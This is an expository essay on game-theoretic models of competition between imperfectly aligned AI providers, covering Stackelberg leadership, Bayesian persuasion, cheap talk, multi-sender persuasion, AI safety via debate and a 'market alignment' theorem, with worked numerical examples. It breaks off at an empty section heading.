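# Competition between imperfectly aligned AI providers: when it gives users better outcomes and when worse

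## The setting: providers who commit first and users who respond

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train AI systems and offer them to the public. People consult these systems before making decisions, such as which treatment to prescribe or which contract to sign. None of the companies wants exactly what its users want. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the ends people intend, have mostly worked on closing that gap in one system at a time. In a smaller and newer literature, researchers assume the gap exists and use game theory and the economics of information to study competition between providers. They examine whether users who can turn to several providers, each misaligned in its own way, end up closer to what a fully aligned system would give them or further from it.

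Suppose a doctor is choosing between drugs, and a medical AI model has information she lacks. Her patients do worse if she ignores it. The drug company that paid for the model also wants her patients to recover, but it gains whenever she prescribes its own product. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) use a case like this in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* to illustrate what they mean by misalignment. They add that misalignment can also have a technical cause, since alignment is hard and a developer may try to serve the user's interests and fail.

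Game theorists describe what a player wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to each combination of an action and a state of the world. The doctor's action is the prescription, and the state is whatever the patient has. Since she does not know the state, she picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is her average utility over the possible states, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. Every provider has a utility function over the same actions and states, and its misalignment is the difference between its function and the doctor's. A provider in this model cares about what the user does and how things turn out for her, but has no separate interest in subscription fees, market share or approval ratings. Much of the case against competition starts by adding these interests to the model.

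A player's best response is the strategy that gives it the highest utility, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player plays a best response, so none can gain by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, and a game can have several. Collina and colleagues therefore look for a level of utility that the user is guaranteed to reach in every equilibrium.

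### Leaders, followers and commitment

A company trains and releases a model, and users then decide what to do with it. The standard tool for games with this order comes from the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market with two firms. One firm, the leader, chooses how much to produce, and the other, the follower, sees that quantity before choosing its own.

Suppose that the price equals 12 minus total output and that production costs nothing. The game is solved backwards, starting with the follower. If the leader produces *q* units, the follower earns most by producing (12 − *q*)/2. The leader can work this out, so it knows that the price will be (12 − *q*)/2 and its own profit will be *q*(12 − *q*)/2. That profit is highest at *q* = 6, and the follower then produces 3. If the two firms chose at the same time, each would have to best-respond to the other's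 quantity, which happens only when both produce 4. A monopolist would produce 6.

| | First firm's output | Second firm's output | Total | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 6 | none | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Both firms move together | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Leader, then follower | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 18 and 9 |

Buyers gain from competition here, and they gain most when one firm leads. But these buyers can see the price and get the same good from either seller, and neither is usually true for someone buying advice.

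The leader earns 18 instead of 16. Open Yale Courses' *Lecture 14* attributes this advantage to commitment and to what the follower knows, rather than to speed, and adds that many games have no first-mover advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who visibly moves first will lose. Osborne (2017), in *ECO316*, a set of lecture slides on applied game theory, makes the same point by asking whether the leader would want to change its output once the follower has moved. It would, because the best quantity against a follower making 3 units is 4.5, which would bring in 20.25. Yet a leader free to cut back would be worse off, because the follower would anticipate the revision, ignore the opening quantity and become the effective leader. The follower would then make 6 units, leaving the other firm with 3 units and a profit of 9.

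A still simpler example of Osborne's has an incumbent firm facing a challenger. If the challenger stays out, the incumbent gets 2 and the challenger 1. If the challenger enters, the incumbent can fight, which leaves both with 0, or give way, which leaves the challenger with 2 and the incumbent with 1. The challenger enters because it knows the incumbent will give way. If the incumbent could not give way, the challenger would stay out, so having fewer options would raise the incumbent's payoff from 1 to 2.

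Commitment here means fixing a strategy before the others move and not changing it later. The others must also be able to observe that strategy. If the follower could not observe the leader's quantity, the leader would gain nothing by choosing early, and the two firms would be back at 4 and 4.

### What an AI provider commits to

In Collina and colleagues' game, a provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its system replies given the information the system has and the conversation so far. In practice, the rule is a particular model with a particular safety layer and refusal policy.

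1. All the providers choose their conversation rules at the same time.
2. The user sees the rules and decides how she will question the systems and how she will act on what they tell her.
3. Chance settles the state of the world, what the user observes for herself, and what the systems observe.
4. The user talks to each system separately, over a limited number of rounds.
5. She acts, and everyone receives the utility that goes with her action and the state.

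The user's strategy can be elaborate. She might ask every system the same question, or show the most promising answer to the other systems and ask them to criticize it. Whichever strategy she chooses is a best response to the providers' rules, and the providers know that it will be. The providers are joint leaders with a single follower, and the relevant Nash equilibrium is the one among them.

Collina and colleagues argue that commitment is a reasonable assumption for real AI companies because a deployed model consists of static weights (the numbers that training produces), training is expensive, and a model keeps little memory from one session to the next. They concede that the assumption will fit less well as AI agents retain more information over time. But a company can already change a deployed model's standing instructions overnight, so its commitment is looser than a fixed rule. The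 user also never reads the rule, and infers it from which product she is using and how it has answered her and other people before. If she infers wrongly, she is in the position of a follower who cannot see the leader's output, and the formal model's predictions about her are less reliable.

Writers on AI also use Stackelberg's model to describe one developer leading another. The first developer decides how much to spend on safety, or how soon to release, and a rival sees this and responds. This is closer to Stackelberg's original model of two firms, since the user is not one of the two players, and it belongs to the argument about haste. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) models regulators and AI firms as leader and follower, with either side able to lead. Below, providers lead and users follow unless one developer is described as leading another.

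To tell whether competition helps the user, one needs something to measure her outcome against. Collina and colleagues use what can be called the aligned-provider benchmark: the expected utility she would get from one provider whose utility function is identical to her own, and which therefore picks the conversation rule that serves her best. This is a high standard, though it stops short of omniscience. Above it lies the first-best, the expected utility she would have if she held all the systems' information as well as hers. In symbols, with *a* for her action, *y* for the state, *u* for her utility function, and *x* for information,

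first-best = E[ max over *a* of E[ *u*(*a*, *y*) | *x*(user), *x*(systems) ] ].

Even a perfectly aligned provider can fall short of the first-best if the conversation is too short or the messages too coarse to convey everything that matters. When the messages are rich enough, the benchmark equals the first-best.

### One informant with aims of his own

Before considering competition, we can use Bayesian persuasion to study how badly a user can do with a single provider. In this model, an informed sender commits to a rule for revealing information to influence what a receiver does. The receiver knows the rule and why the sender chose it, and she updates her beliefs correctly after each message.

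In an appendix, Collina and colleagues work through an example in which a judge must convict or acquit a defendant. Before hearing anything, she believes the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. This starting belief is called a prior. The payoffs are as follows:

| Verdict | Truth | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence attorney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convict | Guilty | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Convict | Innocent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
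| Acquit | Guilty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Acquit | Innocent | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The judge wants the right verdict. The defence attorney always prefers an acquittal, though he does prefer it more strongly when his client is innocent, so he is misaligned with her only in part. (The prosecutor's column comes into play once the judge hears both lawyers.)

With no information, the judge expects a payoff of 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3 from convicting and 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3 from acquitting, so she convicts everybody. With full information, she would always reach the right verdict and receive 2, so the information is worth 2 − 5/3 = 1/3 to her. The question is how much of that 1/3 she gains when the defence attorney is her only source.

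Saying nothing gets the attorney a conviction every time and a payoff of 0. Revealing everything gets his innocent clients off, which is worth 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 to him. He can do better than either. Let him commission a forensic test that clears every innocent defendant and also, because it is a blunt test, clears a fraction *x* of the guilty ones. He reports the result honestly. When the judge hears "cleared", the probability that the defendant is guilty is

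(2/3)*x* ÷ ((2/3)*x* + 1/3) = 2*x*/(2*x* + 1).

She acquits if this is at most 1/2 (the example has her acquit when she is indifferent), which requires *x* to be at most 1/2. The attorney's expected payoff, 2/3 + (2/3)*x*, increases with *x*, so he chooses a test that clears exactly half of the guilty. His payoff rises to 1, and the judge acquits two-thirds of defendants even though she knows that only one-third are innocent.

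The judge acquits the innocent (1/3 × 2), acquits half of the guilty (1/3 × 1) and convicts the other half (1/3 × 2), for a total payoff of 5/3. She would get the same payoff by convicting everyone unheard. The attorney chose *x* so that when the test clears someone, she is indifferent between the two verdicts and would lose nothing by convicting. When the test does not clear someone, she convicts, as she would have done anyway. She therefore learns a great deal about the defendants without increasing her payoff. A lawyer who shared her aims would tell her the truth, so the aligned-provider benchmark is 2, and she remains 1/3 below it.

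*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the paper that introduced the model, gives the example of a prosecutor who does the same thing in the other direction. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, and only 30% of defendants are guilty. The investigation that is best for the prosecutor leads the judge to convict 60% of defendants. She is right in 70% of cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone. The paper also gives a general method for finding the most the sender can get. The method is to plot the sender's expected payoff against the receiver's belief, draw the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below the plot, and read the curve's height at the prior. For the defence attorney, the payoff is 2 − *p* when the probability of guilt *p* is at most one half, and 0 when it is higher. The curve is a straight line from 1.5 at *p* = 1/2 to 0 at *p* = 1.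 Its height at the prior of 2/3 is 1, which matches the calculation above.

The judge gained nothing from the attorney's half-alignment. Suppose that acquitting a guilty client were worth only 0.1 to him instead of 1. His payoff would still rise with *x*, so he would still choose one half, and she would still get 5/3. He would set *x* to zero, giving her 2, only if he disliked seeing the guilty go free. A little misalignment on the point that decides his choice hurts her as much as a lot. Kamenica and Gentzkow also report that bringing the two parties' preferences closer together can reduce how much the sender communicates. So a provider that is 90% aligned may not deliver 90% of the benefit.

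A lone provider can still be useful. A sender whose payoff is convex in the receiver's belief, curving upwards as she grows more confident, does best by disclosing everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow give conditions under which this holds and conditions under which the sender does best by disclosing nothing. The courtroom is a hard case because there are only two verdicts and the attorney knows exactly how confident the judge must be to change hers.

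The attorney's power also depends on commitment, much as the Stackelberg leader's does. Once he learns that a client is guilty, he would prefer to report that the test cleared the client. If he were free to do so, he would always report "cleared", and the judge would ignore him and convict everyone, returning his payoff to 0. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples of senders who are held to a rule: American prosecutors must by law disclose evidence that favours the accused, medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone, and schools fix a grading policy in advance. They also show that a sender does at least as well with commitment as with any other form of communication with the same receiver. The persuasion model therefore gives the provider its best case, which is a reason for caution in treating 5/3 as a forecast. The judge would do no better here without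 the attorney's commitment, though, because she would then learn nothing useful from him.

Opinions differ on how adding a second provider affects users. Some theorists expect competing providers to reveal information that each would have obscured if it were the only provider. Others expect competition to reward the provider that pleases users, which can differ from serving their interests. A third group worries mainly about races between developers, which reward haste.

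## What economics knew about competing experts

Economists have studied decision-makers with several biased advisers since at least the 1980s. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties reveals everything a decision-maker needs to know. They found that it sometimes does, and later work has mostly refined the conditions under which this happens. Much depends on whether the advisers can lie and whether they can make binding commitments before they know the facts.

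### Advisers who cannot lie

Milgrom and Roberts assume that information is verifiable. An adviser can keep a fact to himself, but he cannot invent one.

Suppose a seller knows that his machine has some grade from 1 to 10 and holds a certificate that proves it. If the grade is 10, he shows the certificate. A buyer who sees no certificate can therefore rule out a 10, which gives the seller of a 9 a reason to show his, and so on down the scale. The buyer learns the grade from a single biased seller, provided she knows that he has a certificate and that he wants her to think well of the machine. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the parties' preferences.

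A buyer who doesn't infer anything from a seller's silence is worse off, and a second seller who gains from the same silence won't help her. Competition is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed decision-maker, but it can help her much more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In a trial, the defense attorney has a reason to produce an alibi if the defendant is innocent, and the prosecutor has a reason to produce fingerprints if he is guilty, so the judge can believe the evidence she sees without having to interpret silence.

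Milgrom and Roberts reach the same conclusion for a decision-maker who is trying to advance the parties' welfare. If she wants to maximise the sum of their payoffs, for example, any mistake gives a lower sum than the best decision would, so at least one party loses by it and has a reason to speak up. The market alignment condition, the subject of the next section, relies on much the same arithmetic. In other settings, according to Milgrom and Roberts, a decision-maker needs both competition and sophisticated scepticism.

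An AI system's answer rarely comes with proof that it is correct. A user can look up a quotation or run code, but a doctor cannot easily verify a prediction about how her patient will respond to a drug.

### Advisers who can say anything

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for advice that is free to give, impossible to verify and not binding on the speaker. Krishna and Morgan asked in *A Model of Expertise* (2001) whether a decision-maker who hears cheap talk gains from a second expert.

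In the simplest version of their model, the state is a number *θ* between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The decision-maker chooses a number *y* and loses (*y* − *θ*)². An expert who knows *θ* and has bias *b* loses (*y* − (*θ* + *b*))², so he always wants her to choose a number that is *b* above the truth. She knows this, so she would discount an exact report, and he would then inflate it further. As a result, he can credibly make only coarse statements. With a bias of 1/40, the most he can credibly tell her is whether *θ* lies between 0 and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, or 0.6 and 1. If *θ* is 0.3, for example, he wants her to choose 0.325. She would choose 0.2 on hearing the range below and 0.45 on hearing the range above. Since 0.325 is halfway between them, he has no reason to lie about which side of 0.3 *θ* is on. Her average loss is 1/120, or about 0.008.

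Suppose she also consults a second expert, who knows *θ* and speaks after hearing the first. Krishna and Morgan prove that the experts never reveal everything in equilibrium. If both are biased in the same direction, she does no better than if she consulted only the less biased one, and she may do worse. The 1999 version of their paper works through an equilibrium in which an expert with a bias of 1/9 joins the one with a bias of 1/40. The boundaries move down to 1/180, 22/180 and 61/180, so she can no longer tell apart values between about 0.34 and 1. Her average loss is about 0.025, three times what it was with the first expert alone.

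Experts with opposite biases are more useful, because each has a reason to contradict the other's exaggerations. Two experts who would each reveal nothing if consulted alone can together reveal the exact state over part of its range. In the 1999 version, however, the decision maker learns nothing from either expert if both are biased enough. The published version adds that experts with opposite biases can reveal the state fully if they are allowed to rebut each other.

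When a decision is a single number, experts' biases can differ only in size and direction. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that the analysis changes when a decision has two or more dimensions. His example, in a 1999 draft, is the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. The car industry was worried about jobs and environmental groups were worried about health, and both knew more than the legislators.

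The outcome can be represented as a point on a plane, with the legislator's ideal at the origin. Each expert wants the outcome as close as possible to his own ideal point. The legislator can let the first expert's report move the outcome only along the line through the origin perpendicular to the direction of his bias. The point on that line nearest to his ideal is the origin, so he does best by telling the truth. She treats the second expert the same way, using the line perpendicular to his bias. Unless the two biases lie along a single line, she learns everything from the two reports together. For example, if the car industry is biased only about jobs and the environmental groups only about health, she asks the industry about health and the groups about jobs.

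Full revelation is possible however large the experts' biases are, as long as they point in different directions. An expert whose ideal is a hundred times further away still has the same nearest point on his line. Battaglini's result also survives a small chance that an expert has misread the state, but he shows that fully revealing equilibria in one dimension do not.

Battaglini's mechanism, though, requires that the legislator know the direction of each bias and that the state be able to take any value. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, dropped the requirement that the state can take any value. When the possible states are bounded, two reports can together imply an impossible state. The decision-maker then knows that somebody has lied but not who, and must still act. They found that no fully revealing equilibrium exists when biases are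 large and do not point in similar directions. In the actual debate, Battaglini reports, each lobby presented evidence on the issue it cared about and almost ignored the other side's issue. That looks more like Milgrom and Roberts's opposed parties, each with facts to show, than like Battaglini's mechanism.

### Several senders who commit

A provider that deploys a fixed AI model has an advantage over an expert in a cheap-talk game because it can commit to a rule for what it reveals. Bayesian persuasion studies senders who can make this commitment, such as an attorney who chooses a forensic test, and economists have extended it to several senders.

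Full revelation is an equilibrium whenever at least two senders can reveal everything. If both do so, neither can keep the receiver uninformed by withholding information, because the other still reveals it. Collina and colleagues use the same argument to show that their game between AI providers has an equilibrium. They also describe how Hossain and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, extended it to cases in which no sender can reveal everything alone but a group of them can. If the message space is large enough, the senders can encode the information redundantly across their messages, as in an error-correcting code, so that the receiver can recover it even when one of them deviates.

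This argument does not guarantee that competition helps the user. Suppose the judge from the courtroom example hears two defence attorneys with identical payoffs, each able to commission any test. Full revelation is an equilibrium, in which the judge gets 2 and each attorney gets 2/3. But in another equilibrium, one attorney commissions the blunt test that clears half of the guilty, and the other adds nothing. Each attorney then gets 1, the most any test could give him, so neither has a reason to deviate. The judge gets 5/3, the same as with one attorney or none.

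A second sender might also make things worse. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) compared the information senders reveal when they compete with what they would reveal if they colluded, and found that competition can either increase or decrease that information. They then identified the condition under which competition cannot reduce information, whatever the senders want. It requires that each sender be able to bring about any feasible, more informative outcome on his own, whatever the others do.

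An example with two drug companies shows what goes wrong when this condition fails. Each company can publish a test showing which patients its own drug suits, but knows nothing about its rival's drug. Each drug suits one patient in five, independently of the other. Half of all patients will buy one of the drugs regardless, and the rest will buy only a drug they know suits them. The first company's share of all patients is shown below, and the second company's is the mirror image.

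| | Rival stays silent | Rival publishes |
|---|---|---|
| First company stays silent | 25% | 40% |
| First company publishes | 20% | 34% |

If only the first company publishes its test, it sells to the 20% of patients whom its drug suits. The determined buyers among the other 80% all go to its rival, whose drug might still suit them. Each company therefore sells more by staying silent, whatever its rival does, so neither publishes. If both had published, each would have sold to 34% of patients, so a single owner of the two drugs would have published both tests, and a regulator who blocked the merger would leave patients knowing less.

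The condition fails here because neither company can publish both tests. If each held both sets of results, silence would no longer be an equilibrium, because either company could publish everything and raise its share from 25% to 34%. Collina and colleagues assume that all the AI systems observe the same information, so their model meets the condition as long as messages are rich enough to convey that information. Real providers know some things their rivals don't, for instance about their own products. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) analyses senders who each privately observe a different component of the state.

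Even where the condition holds, it guarantees only that competition reveals at least as much as collusion would. Two identical attorneys reveal the same amount whether they compete or collude, so competition between them doesn't help the judge.

### When senders commit one after another

Li and Norman (2018), in *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders*, listed three assumptions behind the result that adding senders cannot reduce information: senders can correlate their signals in any way they like, they commit simultaneously, and they do not randomise over their strategies. The paper gives examples in which dropping any one of these assumptions lets an extra sender reduce what the receiver learns.

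The assumption about timing deserves the most attention here, because AI companies release their models one after another. A newcomer who commits last can make the earlier senders more guarded. Suppose a patient has a virus or one of two bacterial infections, B and C, each with probability 1/3. The doctor's payoffs are:

| Treatment | Virus | Infection B | Infection C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 10 | 0 | 0 |
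| General remedy | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Broad antibiotic | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Narrow antibiotic for B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Narrow antibiotic for C | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If the doctor knows nothing, she prescribes the general remedy and gets a payoff of 6. One company earns 2 when she prescribes the broad antibiotic and 1 when she prescribes the general remedy, and it can publish a test that distinguishes viruses from bacteria. If it is the only company, it publishes the test, because a 2/3 chance of earning 2 is better on average than a certain 1. The doctor's expected payoff then rises to about 8.7.

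A second company enters. It earns 2 from the general remedy and 1 from either narrow antibiotic, and its test identifies the exact cause. It decides whether to publish after seeing what the first company has done. If the doctor already knows that the infection is bacterial, the second company does best to tell her which bacterium it is, so that she switches from the broad antibiotic to a narrow one. If she knows nothing, it earns more by staying quiet, because she then uses the general remedy. The first company foresees that publishing would earn it nothing, so it stays quiet and earns 1. The doctor is back at 6, which is 2.7 less than she had before the better-informed company entered.

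If the two companies had committed at the same time, she would have got 10. It would not be stable for both to stay silent, because the first company would gain by publishing. Once it publishes, the second company wants to publish too, and the first cannot then undo the disclosure.

Li and Norman (*Sequential persuasion*, 2021) proved more general results about order. Adding a sender who moves first cannot make the equilibrium less informative. Committing in sequence never produces a more informative equilibrium than committing simultaneously, and with only two possible states it always produces a less informative one. Collina and colleagues' providers commit simultaneously, which is the better timing for the user.

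Order matters much less when the senders want exactly opposite things. In a model by Wenhao Wu, two such senders speak in turn, and the first reveals everything. He gains nothing by withholding information, because the second can use whatever he withholds against him and can always reveal everything himself. In *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, Wu and Ye (2021) compared this game with the one-sender version in the laboratory. Lone senders behaved much as Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory predicts, using noisy tests, and receivers acted on the results. Two competing senders revealed more in total than one did.

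### Opposed senders, chosen senders and AI debate

Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, studied persuaders with exactly opposed interests who commit simultaneously to what they will reveal. A game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains, the other loses. Suppose a defence attorney gets 1 for any acquittal, a prosecutor gets 1 for any conviction, and one defendant in three is innocent. By revealing everything, the attorney can guarantee himself 1/3 on average, and the prosecutor can guarantee himself 2/3. Their payoffs always add up to 1, so in equilibrium neither can get more than his guaranteed amount. If the judge is left with any doubt, one of them can usually exploit it.

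Ravindran and Cui show that the senders reveal the state fully in every equilibrium if and only if their utility functions are "globally nonlinear". Roughly, this rules out groups of states over which a sender's payoff changes linearly with the receiver's belief, because further information about those states would not change his payoff on average. With two states, it is enough that some sender cares what the receiver believes. This result is much stronger than the existence argument because it covers every equilibrium.

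Collina and colleagues object that in a standard model the condition can hold only if the receiver has a different best action for every state. A doctor with a hundred possible diagnoses and ten drugs would not qualify. This objection may matter less than it seems, because she can prescribe correctly without telling apart two illnesses that call for the same drug. AI providers are not in a zero-sum game, which is a bigger obstacle to applying the theorem to them. Similarly, two drug companies compete over whose product the doctor prescribes, but both want the patient to recover.

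So far the receiver has listened to every sender. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl and colleagues, 2020), the senders commit and she then picks one of them to deal with. If the senders are even slightly uncertain about each other's preferences, she gets the whole value of the information in every equilibrium, even with only two senders. Uncertainty would help because a sender has more to fear from being passed over when he does not know that his rival shares his bias. But as Collina and colleagues read the paper, the result also depends on each sender having some chance of being perfectly aligned with the receiver, so it offers limited comfort to a user who doubts that any provider is.

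In other models, senders want the receiver's business for its own sake. In Au and Kawai's (2020) *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, they compete for it by disclosing the quality of what they offer. Each sender discloses more as the number of rivals grows, but disclosure becomes complete only in the limit of infinitely many senders, so two or three providers would not disclose fully.

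In 2018, the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI safety via debate, which also relies on opposed interests. Two AI systems take turns arguing about a claim, and a human judge picks the winner. Each system's only goal is to win, so the game is zero-sum. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy. Their reasoning resembles Krishna and Morgan's result that experts with opposed biases reveal everything once they can answer each other.

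That hope depends on how much work a refutation takes. A false argument may be easy to produce and very hard to refute, and the judge has limited time. Collina and colleagues describe work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024, 2025) on which problems give the honest side a winning strategy that a machine with limited computing power could carry out, while the judging procedure consults a human only a limited number of times. Even where such a strategy exists, training might not lead a system to adopt it. Debate motivated Chen and colleagues (2024) to study how systems can learn to play very large zero-sum games.

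AI debaters and competing AI providers have different goals. A debater tries to get the judge to declare it the winner, whichever side it argues. A provider in Collina and colleagues' game gains when the user takes the action it prefers, whether she credits its system or a rival's. She may choose among many treatments, while a debate ends in one of two verdicts, and the providers may share some goals and differ on others. Debate's designers can make the game zero-sum because they choose what to reward, but a user of commercial systems cannot choose the providers' interests. If every provider gains when she prescribes a drug instead of rest, none of them has a reason to tell her that rest would be enough.

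## The case that competition helps: misalignments that offset each other

AI providers usually share some of their user's aims but not others, so they are neither exactly alike nor exactly opposed to one another. Collina and colleagues prove that in this mixed case, if the providers' misalignments roughly cancel out in a suitably weighted average, the user does almost as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned provider. This holds even if no provider is close to aligned. They first released the paper in September 2025 and revised it in February 2026, and it appeared at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning.

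### Market alignment

When the user takes action *a* in state *y*, her utility is *u*(*a*, *y*) and the utilities of the *k* providers are *U*₁(*a*, *y*) to *U*ₖ(*a*, *y*), all between 0 and 1. As before, the providers commit to their conversation rules simultaneously, and the user then responds.

The providers satisfy market alignment with error *ε* if there are weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

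−*ε* ≤ *w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*) ≤ *ε*

for every action and every state. In words, some weighted average of the providers' utilities, shifted up or down by a fixed amount, never differs from the user's utility by more than *ε*. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the providers' utilities, so the condition requires her utility to lie in the hull or close to it, apart from the shift.

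The constant is harmless, because adding the same amount to every outcome changes nobody's choices. Making the weights add up to 1 is only a convenience. The ban on negative weights matters more, because a weight of −1 would count a provider that wanted the exact opposite of what the user wants as a perfect match, even though such a provider would never willingly help her.

Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with the doctor who consults drug companies' models. Since each drug has only one manufacturer, a sale for one company is a lost sale for another, so the commercial parts of their utilities sum to zero. Averaging the companies' utilities leaves only the interest in recovery that they share with the doctor.

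Suppose there are two drugs, A and B, and each patient responds to only one of them. The doctor's utility is 0.7 if she prescribes the right drug and 0.3 if she prescribes the wrong one. Each company's utility is the doctor's, plus 0.3 if she prescribes its drug or minus 0.3 if she prescribes its rival's.

| Prescription | Drug that suits the patient | Doctor | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
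| A | A | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| A | B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| B | A | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| B | B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Both companies are badly misaligned. Even for a patient who needs drug B, company A gets a utility of 0.6 if drug A is prescribed and only 0.4 if drug B is, and company B is just as partial to its own drug. Yet in every row the average of the two companies' utilities equals the doctor's, so *ε* is zero. Biases of different sizes can also cancel. If company A's bias were three times company B's, a weight of one quarter on company A and three quarters on company B would cancel them.

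A bias that every provider shares does not cancel out. Suppose the doctor could also prescribe rest, and both companies lost 0.2 whenever she prescribed it. Every weighted average would then include that loss. The best choice of the constant *c* would split the difference between rest and the drugs, leaving *ε* at 0.1.

Companies that cared only about sales would also fail the market alignment condition. Their utilities would average to a constant, which doesn't depend on whether the patient recovers. The doctor might still do well, because Ravindran and Cui's theorem about zero-sum senders can apply to such companies. Market alignment is therefore enough for a good outcome but not always necessary.

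Commercial rivalry is only one possible source of market alignment. Another is random error. Suppose every developer tries to give its system the user's utility function and misses, with errors that are independent and average out to zero. Collina and colleagues show that the plain average of the systems' utilities then comes within *ε* of hers, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, if the number of systems *k* is greater than

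ln(2 × actions × states ÷ *δ*) ÷ (2*ε*²).

The number of systems required rises slowly with the complexity of the decision and quickly with the accuracy wanted. With 10 treatments and 100 possible states, being 95% sure of an *ε* of 0.1 takes 530 systems. The formula allows for bad cases, so fewer may be enough, but it gives no guarantee for a market with half a dozen large providers. Collina and colleagues also tested the idea on real language models and found that the best weighted average of their ratings was closer to the target than any single model's ratings.

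### Why every equilibrium serves the user

Suppose drug A suits 60% of patients and the doctor cannot tell which ones. With no information from either company's model, she prescribes drug A to everyone and gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. If she can learn from either model which drug each patient needs, she gets 0.70.

| | Doctor | Company A | Company B | Average of the two companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
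| Both models stay silent | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Either model reveals everything | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Disclosure lowers company A's payoff by 0.08 and raises company B's by 0.40. The companies' average gain is 0.16, the same as the doctor's. Silence is therefore not an equilibrium, because company B would do better by disclosing. The same reasoning rules out any other outcome that leaves the doctor below 0.70. If she gets less than that, so do the companies on average, and at least one of them would do better by revealing everything.

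Theorem 1 of Collina and colleagues extends this argument to any number of providers and to an *ε* above zero. The user-optimal rule is the conversation rule that a perfectly aligned provider would choose. For any equilibrium, let *V* be the user's expected utility and *V*ᵢ be provider *i*'s. Suppose one provider switches to the user-optimal rule while the others keep theirs. Let *V*′ be the user's expected utility after the switch, and *V*ᵢ′ be provider *i*'s if it is the one that switches.

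1. The user can ignore the other providers and treat the one that switched as if it were the only one. She will do this unless she has something better to do, so *V*′ is at least the aligned-provider benchmark.
2. In an equilibrium no provider gains by changing its rule, so *V*ᵢ′ ≤ *V*ᵢ for every provider.
3. Multiply each of these inequalities by the provider's weight and add them up. No weight is negative, so none of the inequalities changes direction, and *w*₁*V*₁′ + … + *w*ₖ*V*ₖ′ ≤ *w*₁*V*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*V*ₖ.
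4. By market alignment, the sum on the left is at least *V*′ − *c* − *ε*, and the sum on the right is at most *V* − *c* + *ε*.
5. It follows that *V*′ − *c* − *ε* ≤ *V* − *c* + *ε*. The constant cancels, which leaves *V* ≥ *V*′ − 2*ε*. The user therefore gets at least the benchmark minus 2*ε*.

The error counts twice because the weighted average may be too high by *ε* in the equilibrium and too low by *ε* after the switch.

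This guarantee is useful only if *ε* is less than half of what full advice would add to the user's utility. Advice can raise the doctor's utility by at most 0.16, so once *ε* reaches 0.08, the theorem guarantees her no more than she would get without advice. In Collina and colleagues' simulations, the user usually did better than the bound, but in some cases her worst equilibrium matched it exactly.

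Milgrom and Roberts make a similar argument about parties who can prove what they know. Here, a provider instead commits to a rule and so gives up the ability to mislead.

Competition is not always needed to offset biases. If one owner bought both drug companies in the example, it would have no reason to favour either drug and would share the doctor's aims. Whenever equal weights work, a merged provider that maximised the total would serve the user perfectly well. Separate companies can do better when their biases differ in size. If company A's bias is much larger than company B's, an owner of both would favour drug A, but as competitors the companies still satisfy market alignment, with a smaller weight on company A.

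### When it must not matter who switches

Step 4 of the proof treats *V*′ as a single number, which is correct only if the user takes the same actions in the same states no matter which provider switches. Collina and colleagues call this the identical induced distribution condition.

The condition can fail when the systems can convey only a little information. Suppose that an illness is either bacterial or viral and either severe or mild, and that each system can answer only one yes-or-no question. It would help the doctor most to know whether the illness is bacterial. Company A's system currently tells her whether it is severe, and company B's tells her nothing. If company B switches to the bacterial question, she gets both answers, but if company A switches, she learns only whether the illness is bacterial. Neither company may want to switch, but each is rejecting a different outcome. A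 weighted sum of company A's utility in one outcome and company B's in the other no longer equals the doctor's utility in either.

The problem disappears if the user-optimal rule lets her learn the best action given everything that she and the systems know. She then takes that action whichever system informs her, and the other systems have nothing useful to add. One way to meet this condition is to allow messages detailed enough for a provider to pass on everything its system observes. Whether the condition holds then depends on the user's decision and on how much information the messages can convey, not on the providers' aims.

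Learning the exact best action from a conversation is difficult. Collina and colleagues also prove a version of their result for a user who learns only roughly what each action is worth, and who chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best one.

### Choosing one provider after a trial

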